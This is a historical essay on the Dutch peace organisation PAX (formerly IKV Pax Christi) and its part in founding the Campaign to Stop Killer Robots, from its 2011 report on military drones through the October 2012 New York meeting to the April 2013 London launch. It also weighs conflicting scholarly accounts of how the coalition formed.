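# How PAX of the Netherlands helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

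## PAX and its work on military robots before the campaign, to 2012

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation called IKV Pax Christi until 2014, was one of seven groups that agreed to form the coalition in New York in October 2012. When the campaign launched publicly in London the following April, IKV Pax Christi was one of nine organisations on the steering committee, which led the campaign (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013).

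By 2012, PAX had spent about ten years in coalitions against other weapons. In 2011 it had published a report on military robots that did not call for a ban.

### Autonomous weapons and drones

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. The early campaign called these "fully autonomous weapons". A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. The Reaper, an armed drone that the United States and Britain fly, has a ground crew who watch video from the aircraft, and a person decides whether to fire.

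PAX's *Killer Robots* uses the Kargu, a small attack drone that appeared in the fighting in Libya, as its contrasting example. According to a UN report, its users had programmed it to attack without needing a data link to an operator. Without a link, nobody can look at the target and call off the strike. PAX says the difference is that, for a period after activation, the weapon can attack without anyone's direct approval, so its user does not know exactly where or when it will attack.

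### Who IKV Pax Christi were

PAX grew out of two church bodies, Pax Christi Netherlands and the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV, Inter-Church Peace Council). Pax Christi Netherlands began in Utrecht in 1948 as the Dutch branch of a Catholic movement that had started in France at the end of the Second World War. Nine denominations founded IKV in 1966 to study questions of war and peace. Both were leading organisations in the Dutch peace movement, which in 1983 brought 550,000 people to The Hague for what PAX calls the largest protest march in the country's history.

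According to PAX, Pax Christi put its peace programmes, staff and finances into a joint organisation with IKV in 2006. A Dutch newspaper report, *Nieuwe naam voor Nederlandse vredesbeweging* (2014), dates the partnership to 2007. Both parent organisations still exist and oversee the joint organisation's mission. The joint organisation mainly supported local peace groups in places such as South Sudan and Colombia. It also had a security and disarmament team in the Netherlands that worked on nuclear weapons, arms exports, mines, cluster munitions, depleted uranium and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas.

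The movement changed its name to PAX on 29 January 2014. PAX (2014) explained that the new name made clear that it worked for peace. Bosman, a member of the IKV board, wrote in *PAX* that the old name was a mouthful that outsiders could not make sense of, and that its church associations scared off people who might otherwise have taken an interest. According to The Tablet's *Peace rebranded* (2014), the reference to Christ had also hindered work with non-Christian organisations. Six churches remained linked to PAX after the change.

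PAX is a Dutch organisation with a Catholic parent, Pax Christi Netherlands, and a Protestant one. It is separate from Pax Christi International, the Catholic federation with its secretariat in Brussels, of which Pax Christi Netherlands is a national section. Etienne De Jonghe, the federation's secretary general for almost thirty years, said in the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Etienne De Jonghe, Former Secretary General, Pax Christi* (2010) that the Dutch chapter had fused with a Protestant group and developed more and more into "a big project organization".

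### The coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions

Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to prohibit or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, especially civilians, rather than for reasons of national security. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, trace how a fairly stable set of organisations ran one such campaign after another. This model of campaigning dates from October 1992, when six groups met in New York and formed the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They were Human Rights Watch, Handicap International, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Pax Christi joined the campaign later.

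The campaign against landmines was open to many organisations, a small committee set its strategy, and all its members pressed for a total ban on making, stockpiling and using antipersonnel mines. States agreed the treaty in 1997. The International Action Network on Small Arms, which Pax Christi helped found in 1998, lacked the advantage of a single demand. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Amnesty International wanted to talk about human rights, Oxfam and Pax Christi about development and governance, and others about preventing conflict. The members also disagreed about objectives, with some calling for a strong treaty on arms transfers and Human Rights Watch wary of the political consequences.

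The Dutch played a much more central part in the next coalition, which campaigned against cluster munitions. These weapons scatter tens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode remain a danger, like landmines. The coalition began on 13 November 2003 at a conference that Pax Christi hosted in The Hague (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2013). It first asked for a moratorium on use, for money for affected areas, and for states to accept responsibility for what their weapons left behind. It later called for a treaty. When talks in the usual diplomatic forum failed, Norway started a separate process in February 2007, and governments adopted a convention banning the weapons altogether in Dublin in May 2008. The coalition eventually had about 350 member organisations in roughly 100 countries.

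Pax Christi Netherlands contributed research as well as a venue. *Cluster Weapons*, a report by Weidacher, Wezeman and Hollestelle for Pax Christi, reviewed the views of 45 governments on the military value of cluster weapons and on the alternatives, and argued for an international regime. The Dutch government supported the report. Later, as its own task within the coalition, Pax Christi joined the Belgian group Netwerk Vlaanderen in a campaign, begun in 2009, to end investment in the manufacturers of cluster weapons. In 2013 the Netherlands prohibited its financial institutions from investing directly in these manufacturers, according to PAX's *Cluster Munitions*.

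The Dutch group may also have sat on the coalition's first steering group, but this is less certain. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write, without citing a source, that the 2003 group consisted of the landmine campaign's committee plus "PAX International". That name matches neither the Dutch group, which did not call itself PAX until 2014, nor the Brussels federation, which is called Pax Christi International.

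"PAX International" is most likely a slip for Pax Christi Netherlands, since most of the evidence points to the Dutch. They hosted the launch of the Cluster Munition Coalition, and PAX counts itself among the coalition's founders. De Jonghe named the Irish and Dutch sections as especially active on the issue. A 2010 press release from IKV Pax Christi describes the organisation as a board member of the coalition. Truthout's *Cluster Munition Coalition* also includes IKV Pax Christi in an undated list of the governance board, which presumably dates from between 2006 and 2014 because it uses the double name. The seat is on record only from later years, so a seat in 2003 remains an inference.

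Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada sat on the same governance board, and both later served with IKV Pax Christi on the first steering committee of the robots campaign. This fits Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's prediction that groups that have already made the effort to learn to work together tend to form the next coalition as well.

### "Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?"

The report on military robots, *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, came out in May 2011. Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) ask whether drones and robots help to protect civilians in war zones or put them in greater danger. Both were policy officers in IKV Pax Christi's security and disarmament team, and they used human security as their standard throughout.

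Most of the report concerns remote-controlled machines, and it acknowledges their uses. Robots that defuse roadside bombs save lives, and a drone that circles for hours can show a commander where the civilians are. But the report raises doubts about drones that carry weapons.

One of these doubts rests on a comparison with laser-guided bombs, which should spare civilians because they are more accurate. In practice, according to the paper, armed forces used the extra accuracy to attack targets close to civilians that they would previously have avoided. Faulty intelligence was as common as before, so more civilians could die. Nobody knew in 2011 whether drones had had the same effect. One American think tank estimated that a third of those killed by drones in Pakistan were civilians, while a Pakistani count put the ratio at fifty civilians for every militant.

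They also argue that distance makes killing easier, and that a state that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war too lightly. People on the ground live in fear because they cannot tell an armed drone from an unarmed one. Ali Abu Shahla, an IKV Pax Christi partner in Gaza, said he never knew whether the car in front or behind was the target.

The legal questions about drones are mostly about who answers for what. A drone pilot counts as a combatant, which makes a control centre near Las Vegas a legitimate target. If a strike goes wrong, responsibility might lie with the pilot, with the pilot's commander, or with the field commander who asked for the drone. The authors cite two researchers, Royakkers and Van Est, who doubted that the pilot could reasonably bear it at all, since pilots act on a computer-made picture that they have no means of checking. (IKV Pax Christi returned to armed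 drones in a separate paper in 2013.)

The paper spent only about four pages on autonomy. It said that armed forces wanted autonomous machines because they need fewer operators, react faster than people, and can carry on when the signal fails, as it often does under water. In 2011 a human being still decided whether to fire, and the paper said that a person would probably always make the final decision, especially on hostile acts. It did not treat autonomous weapons as imminent, and noted that the US Air Force assumed it would have autonomous armed aircraft in operation by 2047.

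Their legal objection is that such a machine may leave nobody to hold responsible, while the law of war largely presupposes that someone can answer for the violence. If an autonomous drone kills civilians, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the programmer or neither is at fault. It is already difficult to pick the right person out of the chain of people behind a piloted drone, but the chain behind an autonomous one may have no suitable person in it.

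The paper's ethical objection is that a system running on binary code cannot respect the dignity of nearby civilians when a question has no yes-or-no answer, such as whether a force may attack an anti-aircraft gun on the roof of a school or an enemy unit that has taken cover in a busy market. The paper takes an example from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*, in which a maker of autonomous army vehicles explains that the vehicle should stop for a child and run over a man with a grenade launcher. This leaves unclear what the vehicle should do if a child is holding the grenade launcher. A human soldier might calm the child and persuade him to hand it over. The paper concludes that autonomous weapons "seem unsuitable for use in war zones".

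Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Computers work in ones and zeros, but that does not limit them to yes-or-no judgements. Another example from Singer, a computer that cannot tell an apple from a tomato, describes a limit that image recognition overcame years ago. The argument about responsibility is stronger because it does not depend on how well a machine recognises objects.

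Oudes and Zwijnenburg also acknowledge a large grey area. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship's gun system made by Thales, shoots down incoming projectiles by itself because people are too slow and inaccurate to do it. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition above, yet they accept that it clearly makes soldiers safer. They contrast it with a weapon of the same type that killed nine people during a South African test in 2007, and with the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, an error that some blame on identification software. They conclude that thinking about the limits of automation is essential, but they do not say where those limits lie.

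### A debate, and some rules, but no ban

The report calls most clearly for a debate, in the Netherlands and internationally, before the decision on whether to acquire robots became hard to reverse. Such a debate was timely because in the spring of 2011, in the middle of budget cuts, the Dutch government had set aside €100 million for a system of four long-endurance drones. They were for gathering intelligence, but leaked American cables suggested that the defence ministry was interested in the Reaper. The ministry declined to comment.

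IKV Pax Christi also wanted new weapon technologies to undergo ethical and legal review before anyone used them. It wanted states that already flew armed drones to be more open about how they used them and how many civilians died. In its chapter on law, the paper said that international law had no sufficient framework for extrajudicial killings by drone, and probably none for any use of drones. It called for such a framework as quickly as possible, with the protection of civilians at its centre. The paper condemned the killings as morally unacceptable.

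These requests do not include a ban on autonomous weapons. The closest the paper comes is a principle in its conclusions that humans must remain in control in war and must never leave interpretation and decisions to computers. Taken strictly, that would rule out any weapon that picks its own targets, including the Goalkeeper. But the paper does not turn the principle into a demand on states, and the legal framework it calls for is for drones. On armed or autonomous robots, it says only that a first assessment left "negative feelings".

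This restraint was probably deliberate. The introduction places the report in the tradition of IKV Pax Christi's work for the treaties against mines and cluster munitions, so the organization was familiar with calls for a ban. The report also mentions an appeal for arms control on military robots, but does not join it. The appeal came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that later sat on the campaign's steering committee.

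Others asked for a ban before IKV Pax Christi did. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work to ban landmines, called for one in an article in April 2011. The British group Article 36 followed in March 2012, some months before Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity*. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots presented its steering committee in 2013, it credited Williams and Article 36 with those calls, but for IKV Pax Christi it listed only the title and date of the 2011 report.

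## The founding meeting in New York, October 2012, and how the coalition came about

A few academics had been asking for controls on autonomous weapons for years before any large organisation took an interest. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in The Guardian in 2007 against robots that make their own decisions about killing. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. According to the campaign's timeline, *The story so far*, the four called from the start for a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems. ICRAC's members asked for a treaty at a workshop in Berlin in 2010.

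ICRAC's founders wrote papers and Sharkey talked to journalists, with little effect. Sharkey later told fellow campaigners that it had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross both turned the subject down at first as "too science-fiction", according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who cite the political scientist Charli Carpenter.

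One experienced campaigner did respond, Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, a British group in the coalition against cluster munitions. In March 2008 he expressed interest in a campaign against autonomous weapons once the work on cluster munitions was over. According to the campaign's timeline, Landmine Action supported a treaty that year. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that Moyes found little support inside the organisation, and nothing came of the idea for four years.

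### Article 36 and Human Rights Watch take up the issue

In 2011 Moyes left to found Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that no existing organisation would have given him and Moyes the freedom to work on any weapon that needed attention.

Human Rights Watch was moving more slowly. Mary Wareham, of its arms division, told the same researchers that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011. Staff then passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency".

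On 5 March 2012, Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The argument in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, by Bolton, Nash and Moyes, starts with landmines. A mine explodes when a foot presses on it, and an autonomous weapon also uses force in response to a signal, perhaps a shape on an infra-red sensor. In both cases a machine kills without anyone deciding that this particular person should die. Bolton, Nash and Moyes held that only human beings should distinguish between soldiers and civilians. They wanted a "red line" at fully autonomous targeting, for simple devices as well as advanced ones.

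That line would also cover anti-vehicle mines, which were still legal, and the authors conceded that missile defence might need to be considered separately. IKV Pax Christi had faced the same difficulty with the Goalkeeper gun a year earlier.

Article 36 describes itself as the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban. This is true only if ICRAC, which had wanted a prohibition since 2009, does not count as one. Article 36 acknowledged that it was building on ICRAC's work, and noted in a 2013 paper on British policy that its own staff were part of ICRAC.

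Soon after Article 36's call, Human Rights Watch began work on a report of its own.

### The meeting of 19 October 2012

Human Rights Watch invited "a dozen activists" from a handful of organisations to New York, as Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, recalls. They were to discuss what to do about military investment in artificial intelligence and other new technologies. The fullest list of those present is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, from late 2013, which names seven organisations:

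- ICRAC
- Article 36
- Human Rights Watch
- IKV Pax Christi
- Mines Action Canada, a coalition of Canadian groups that had worked on landmines and cluster munitions
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Jody Williams had set up with five other peace laureates
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, whose main concern is weapons of mass destruction

The organisations at the meeting agreed to start a campaign and call it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its goal would be a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, meaning one agreed before the weapons were in use. According to Wareham, they also wanted to establish the principle of human control over the use of force. They would form the steering committee and then invite others to endorse the campaign, which did not yet have money, staff or a website.

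This was a new position for IKV Pax Christi, which had not called for a ban in its 2011 report. The campaign's records contain no explanation of how the organization came to adopt it.

The accounts of the New York meeting also do not show what IKV Pax Christi argued there or who spoke for it. The most likely person is Miriam Struyk, a programme director whom the Catalan peace institute ICIP introduced in February 2014 as a co-founder of the campaign. But in their article for the institute, Struyk and Merel Ekelhof, an intern at IKV Pax Christi, give the meeting only two sentences, writing that many organisations shared their concerns and decided to work together. Struyk (2014), in *Time out for killer robots*, calls PAX a co-founder and moves on to that month's events at the United Nations. Wareham does not single out anyone's contribution either. None of these accounts shows whether IKV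 Pax Christi helped to shape the plan or simply agreed to it.

Over the next two days, 20 and 21 October, a larger group of campaigners met in New York for a summit on humanitarian disarmament, timed for the twentieth anniversary of the campaign against landmines. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' timeline, 40 organisations committed there to act against fully autonomous weapons. The Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit's public *Communiqué* (2012) does not mention robots or autonomy. Its signatories, including IKV Pax Christi, asked states to tackle "existing and emerging issues of concern". They may have made the commitment in the room and left it out of the text. Either way, the new campaign was not yet public.

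The signatories wrote that the best weapons treaties had come from the will of a large majority and rarely from consensus, which lets a few reluctant states block everyone else.

### "Losing Humanity"

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published a report on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* mainly argues that these weapons could not meet the standards of the law of war. Soldiers must tell civilians from combatants and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch held that both tasks need human judgement. To tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, for example, a soldier has to understand what the person intends, which it said a robot could not do. It cited predictions that such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, and called for a ban before they did.

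Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first public policy on the subject from any government. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not rule out autonomous weapons.

The campaign has described *Losing Humanity* as the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. This description is fair to IKV Pax Christi, because its earlier report was mostly about drones.

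Article 36 welcomed the report, but its *Killer robots debate gets serious* warned against tying the case too closely to claims about what robots would or would not be able to do. A reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva made the point more sharply, asking how anyone knew that a robot could never understand intentions, and how well soldiers understood them anyway. The warning was a good one, because machines have become much better at interpreting visual information since 2012, and an argument from their incompetence weakens each time they improve. Article 36's own objection, that a machine should not make the decision to kill, does not depend on how capable machines are.

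### Conflicting dates and names

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the New York meeting on 17 November 2012, two days before *Losing Humanity* came out, rather than in October. Like the campaign, they list seven organisations, but only four are the same: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and PAX. In place of ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, they name Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe.

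The October date has much better support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave it as 19 October in its launch press release, six months after the meeting. In its article on *Losing Humanity*, Article 36 also placed the meeting in October, before the report came out. In a statement to a UN committee in October 2015, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) said that "this month marks three years" since the meeting, and Wareham gave the same month when stepping down as coordinator in 2021. These are all people from inside the campaign, but they were there and had no obvious reason to move the date by a month. Many of the people concerned were also due in New York that weekend for the summit, which made 19 October a practical date to meet.

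Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen cite no source for their date or their list. The list also fits badly with their own evidence. They quote Wareham as saying that the organisations "sitting around the table" would become the steering committee, but the committee members they name as of the launch include ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, and none of their three extra organisations.

Their account of ICRAC may have a simpler explanation. Wareham told them that Human Rights Watch first talked to groups it knew from the cluster munitions campaign and only "eventually" approached Sharkey. They place that approach after the founding meeting, but if it came shortly before, Wareham's recollection and the campaign's list are both right.

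PAX's own dates vary too. In its Dutch policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), PAX writes that it set up the campaign with other groups in 2013, probably counting from the public launch that year. Struyk and Ekelhof date the New York meeting to October 2011, which is almost certainly a slip for 2012. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on PAX's place among the founders, as both lists of seven include it.

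### Did the others follow Human Rights Watch?

Carpenter, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been following autonomous weapons since 2007 as a case study in why only some causes win international attention. She argues that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups look to them before committing time and money, so a cause that the gatekeepers ignore tends to stay marginal, however deserving it is. She identifies Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross as the gatekeepers on weapons.

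Autonomous weapons seem to be a good example of an issue that gained support once a major organization adopted it. ICRAC campaigned for years and got nowhere, but a large coalition formed soon after Human Rights Watch took an interest. On the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, Carpenter explained on Duck of Minerva why she expected it to matter so much. She argued that Human Rights Watch had the standing to make a fringe subject respectable, and that a full report showed a commitment that a press release would not. *Losing Humanity* also separated autonomous weapons from drones and put the protection of civilians first, which she thought was the argument most likely to reach lawyers and armed forces. She predicted that Human Rights Watch would lead a coalition including many of its old partners.

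By then the coalition had existed for a month. Carpenter later wrote, in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report. Seven of them had agreed to form it before the report came out, so the report cannot have prompted them to join.

This weakens the details of her account more than its main idea. Human Rights Watch had been working on the report for months, and it also sent the invitations. The founders could have been responding to its decision to take part, which they would have known about before the public did. The campaign's later growth fits her account better. About 30 organisations came to a conference in London in April 2013, and 29 had signed up by mid-May.

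### Or did old colleagues compete for a new issue?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter gives the large organisations too much credit. They attribute this founding, like those of the earlier coalitions, to old partners regrouping, and they particularly emphasise the role of individual staff. When one campaign winds down, its staff look for another that suits their skills. Staff also have a reason to join early, because whoever starts a campaign largely decides its demands and who runs it.

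To test this, the two researchers compared six campaigns, from landmines to killer robots. They mapped the links between member organisations' websites to find the most central groups, then interviewed people from those groups and asked whom else they considered important. They also traced careers through campaign documents and LinkedIn and Facebook profiles. This method is good at showing who is connected to whom, but less good at showing who persuaded whom in 2012.

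By one count, which lists eight organisations on the steering committee at the launch, seven had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been. Wareham had helped Jody Williams coordinate that campaign, and Williams commented extensively on drafts of *Losing Humanity*. Steve Goose, who edited the report and headed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, was married to Williams. Article 36 also writes that many of the people at the October meeting had already worked together on landmines and cluster munitions.

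The evidence about PAX is thin. In March 2017 the researchers interviewed Daan Kayser, who worked on disarmament at PAX, in Utrecht. After describing how Anne Feltham, of the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade, got involved through contacts at Human Rights Watch and other organisations central to the landmine campaign, they write only that "the same goes for" Kayser. They do not quote Kayser or say whether Kayser had any part in the founding. The interview supports the idea that personal contacts drew people into the campaign, but it does not show why IKV Pax Christi went to New York in 2012.

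The claim about competition is harder to accept. It rests mainly on timing, since Human Rights Watch did not act on the memo until after Article 36 had called for a ban. Human Rights Watch may have feared losing control of the issue, but the call could equally have persuaded people there that the subject was worth pursuing, and the researchers do not quote anyone at Human Rights Watch on which it was. Human Rights Watch then invited Article 36 to help lead the campaign, which would be odd if it saw the group as a competitor.

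They also argue that Human Rights Watch moved early so that a call for a ban would win out over the regulation that ICRAC preferred. But ICRAC had called for a prohibition from its first year. Sharkey had asked for regulation in 2007, before the committee existed, which may explain the confusion.

Their point about free time and money has a similar weakness. Although work on cluster munitions had slowed after the convention took effect in 2010, many of the same people were already campaigning against nuclear weapons and explosive weapons. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told the researchers that running three campaigns at once had left all of them short of resources.

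### Where the 2011 report fits

IKV Pax Christi's report fits neither explanation well. Under Carpenter's account, smaller groups should wait for a signal from a gatekeeper, but IKV Pax Christi published five months before autonomous weapons appeared in the memo at Human Rights Watch. However, no coalition followed the report, and the organisation joined one only when Human Rights Watch called a meeting, much as Carpenter would predict.

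Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen do not discuss the report. They stress that several steering committee members had never worked on autonomous weapons, and take this as a sign that old ties mattered more than knowledge of the subject. IKV Pax Christi had both the ties and the knowledge, so its case cannot show which mattered more. The organisation also does not look much like one competing for an issue, since it had written about autonomous weapons in 2011 and left the call for a ban to others.

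The only clue to why Human Rights Watch chose its partners comes from the interview with Wareham, who described them as "like-minded NGOs that HRW had worked with on cluster munitions" and did not mention anything they had written about robots.

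## The London launch of April 2013 and who did what

The Association for Aid and Relief Japan, which had campaigned against landmines, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) joined the seven founders over the winter. WILPF joined in December 2012, according to *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* (WILPF, 2013). In April 2013 the nine organisations invited others to a conference in London, and the next day they presented the campaign to the press and to Parliament.

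### The conference of 22 April

Wareham counted about 65 people from 30 groups at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre. The launch press release gives 60 people from 33 organisations, but Wareham's figures are probably better because the report includes a list of names. Most of the participants were British. Only 13 of the groups had joined the campaign. Article 36's invitation, *NGO Conference on Killer Robots, London, 22 April 2013* (2013), also welcomed groups that simply wanted to learn about the subject.

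After speeches by Jody Williams, Noel Sharkey and Steve Goose, the participants split into workshops. The morning sessions dealt with why a ban was needed and the afternoon ones with how to get it. The steering committee planned to turn the results into the campaign's first work plan.

Participants in the technical workshop quickly agreed that people should control attacks, but had more trouble deciding what counts as control. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on has very little control. Yet the participants accepted a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles almost by itself. They also worried that defining some weapons as unacceptable would seem to approve all the others.

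The campaign left the definition open. In a Q&A that October, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that states usually agree on definitions at the end of treaty negotiations. It also suggested that missile defences might count as "automatic" rather than "autonomous", because they follow fixed commands in a structured environment and mostly fire at objects.

This gave IKV Pax Christi a way to deal with the Goalkeeper gun, which had caused difficulty in its 2011 report. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* ("Robotisation of the army a real danger"), classed the Goalkeeper as automatic because it has a limited task and a person can still intervene. The distinction is useful, but it depends on how orderly the surroundings are. The 2011 report had mentioned the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988, which was also flying through airspace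 that a ship's defences were monitoring.

### The public launch and the demand

The campaign held its news conference on the morning of 23 April at the Frontline Club. There it made public the demand agreed in New York for a pre-emptive ban on development, production and use. It called for the ban to be established through an international treaty, along with national laws and other measures.

The main objection was moral. Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crossed a fundamental line, and Goose had told the conference the day before that this argument would prevail. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also raised the familiar objections about the laws of war, responsibility and a lower threshold for going to war, and warned that the weapons could set off an arms race.

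Human Rights Watch preferred a ban to regulation because a ban would be easier to enforce. If the law allowed the weapons in some places or for some purposes, people would have to judge each use and would argue about, for example, what counted as a populated area. Regulation would also allow the weapons to exist, so they could reach governments or armed groups that ignored the rules.

The campaigners pointed to blinding lasers as proof that a pre-emptive ban was possible, since states had prohibited them in 1995 before any army deployed them. But Goose acknowledged that banning autonomous weapons was a larger task, because advanced armed forces saw greater autonomy as the future of warfare. Brian Wood of Amnesty International cautioned the conference against relying too much on the earlier campaigns. Dozens of countries had made landmines, whereas only a few were developing autonomous weapons,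 and those few would have to believe that a ban made them safer.

The rest of the day was aimed at a British audience. A talking robot called David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and British organisations delivered a letter asking the prime minister, David Cameron, to clarify the government's policy and support a treaty. Campaigners then briefed members of both houses of Parliament. Lord West, a retired admiral, said at the briefing that having artificial intelligence choose targets was "quite abhorrent" and should be illegal everywhere, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013).

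The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems. It said its Phalanx guns could fire automatically at missiles, but that a human operator oversaw the whole engagement. This account comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*.

The British government had already promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) objected that the government had never explained what that meant. On a loose reading, a person could send out a weapon and leave it to pick its own targets. Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over every individual attack", which requires a person to exercise real judgement and not merely start the machine. By November, Struyk and Ekelhof were describing meaningful human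 control as the campaign's message. They added that it had to involve more than pressing a button when a light comes on, the example from the technical workshop.

### How the coalition worked

The steering committee took the campaign's main decisions. Five of its nine members counted as international organisations: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash and the Women's International League. The four national members were Article 36, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi. "National" referred mainly to where a group was based. *Time for international action on killer robots*, a campaign statement on Scoop from May 2014, calls the four "national NGOs that work internationally".

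Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator, and Wareham did the job. Any non-governmental organisation, community group or professional association could join if it backed the ban and was willing to do something for it.

The table below combines information from Wareham's report, the press release and Article 36's accounts of the launch. It shows what people did or were due to do in April 2013, which may differ from what the committee had formally agreed.

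| Task | Organisation and people |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the campaign | Human Rights Watch (Mary Wareham) |
| Organising the conference | Article 36 (Laura Boillot) and Human Rights Watch (Kate Castenson, Mary Wareham) |
| Launch events, British policy and British media | Article 36 |
| International media | Human Rights Watch (Kate Castenson) |
| Technical expertise | ICRAC (Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro) |
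| Legal research | Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic (Bonnie Docherty) |
| Workshop on national campaigning | Mines Action Canada (Paul Hannon) and Article 36 (Laura Boillot) |
| Workshop on ethics | ICRAC (Peter Asaro) and IKV Pax Christi (Miriam Struyk) |
| Workshop on messaging | Human Rights Watch (Mary Wareham) and IKV Pax Christi (Miriam Struyk) |

Participants in Hannon's workshop expected the coalition to work like the earlier ones, as an umbrella under which each national campaign worked in its own way. IKV Pax Christi's national campaigning was in the Netherlands, where the government had no policy on autonomous weapons in 2013. In their November article, Struyk and Ekelhof urged the government to develop one soon.

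### IKV Pax Christi in London

IKV Pax Christi sent four people: Struyk, the policy advisers Roos Boer and Wim Zwijnenburg, and the intern Ekelhof. Zwijnenburg had co-written the 2011 report. Only ICRAC, with nine, had more people on the list of participants.

Struyk was one of five people listed on the agenda as leading two workshops each. Of the sixteen places for workshop leaders, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 had five each, IKV Pax Christi and ICRAC had two each, and four members of the steering committee had none. Wareham writes that representatives of the committee led the workshops, which is not quite exact, since one leader on the agenda was a Harvard student intern. It is true of Struyk, whom the November article describes as a member of the campaign's board.

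Participants in the ethics workshop discussed how to answer the claim that autonomous weapons might save civilians by being more precise. Asaro, who reported on the discussion, said one could argue from consequences, since dangerous systems were very likely to spread. But participants thought it stronger to argue from rights, on the grounds that a machine should not decide, without human judgement, to take away someone's right to life. For military audiences, they suggested appealing to virtue, because officers see their work as an honourable profession and dislike the idea of a computer replacing them.

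The argument from rights has the advantage that it would still apply if the machines became very accurate. It also applies beyond the battlefield. Asaro thought a machine that decided by itself to arrest or tear-gas people would violate their rights too. Systems that fire only at missiles or other unmanned machines were harder to fit into the argument, and the workshop's participants left them as a possible subject for treaty negotiations.

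In the messaging workshop, most participants liked the campaign's name, including the choice of "stop" over "ban". Some found the logo boring, but the campaign kept it. Choosing pictures was harder, because science fiction had already given everyone an idea of what a killer robot looks like. Wareham reported that the campaign also needed pictures of people, both those working for a ban and those who could become victims. It also needed a better answer when asked whether the weapons were about to arrive or 20 years away.

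The campaign wanted to say something new at least once a month. ICRAC was preparing a statement by scientists, and Williams was preparing a letter from Nobel peace laureates. Workshop participants also called for more work with faith leaders and military veterans. Work with faith leaders would have suited IKV Pax Christi, which had Catholic and Protestant parent organizations, but Wareham does not record who proposed it.

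None of these conclusions can be credited to Struyk, because the workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Asaro and Wareham reported the results to the full conference. This is weak evidence that Struyk had a smaller role, because Goose was also due to lead two workshops and reported on neither.

Nobody from IKV Pax Christi gave a speech in the plenary sessions or was among the three main organisers whom Goose thanked at the end. The press release listed five main spokespersons and four experts for journalists, all from Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC and the Nobel Women's Initiative.

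So IKV Pax Christi did not organise the launch or provide any of its spokespersons. The same is true of several other members of the committee, including Pugwash and the Women's International League, which is not on the list of participants. The speakers suited the occasion, as journalists in London would want a Nobel laureate, a well-known British roboticist and people who could discuss British policy. The list of spokespersons is therefore a poor guide to who had influence in the committee. IKV Pax Christi may have helped to shape the demand or the strategy in the six months before the launch, but the accounts of these two days do not show whether it did.

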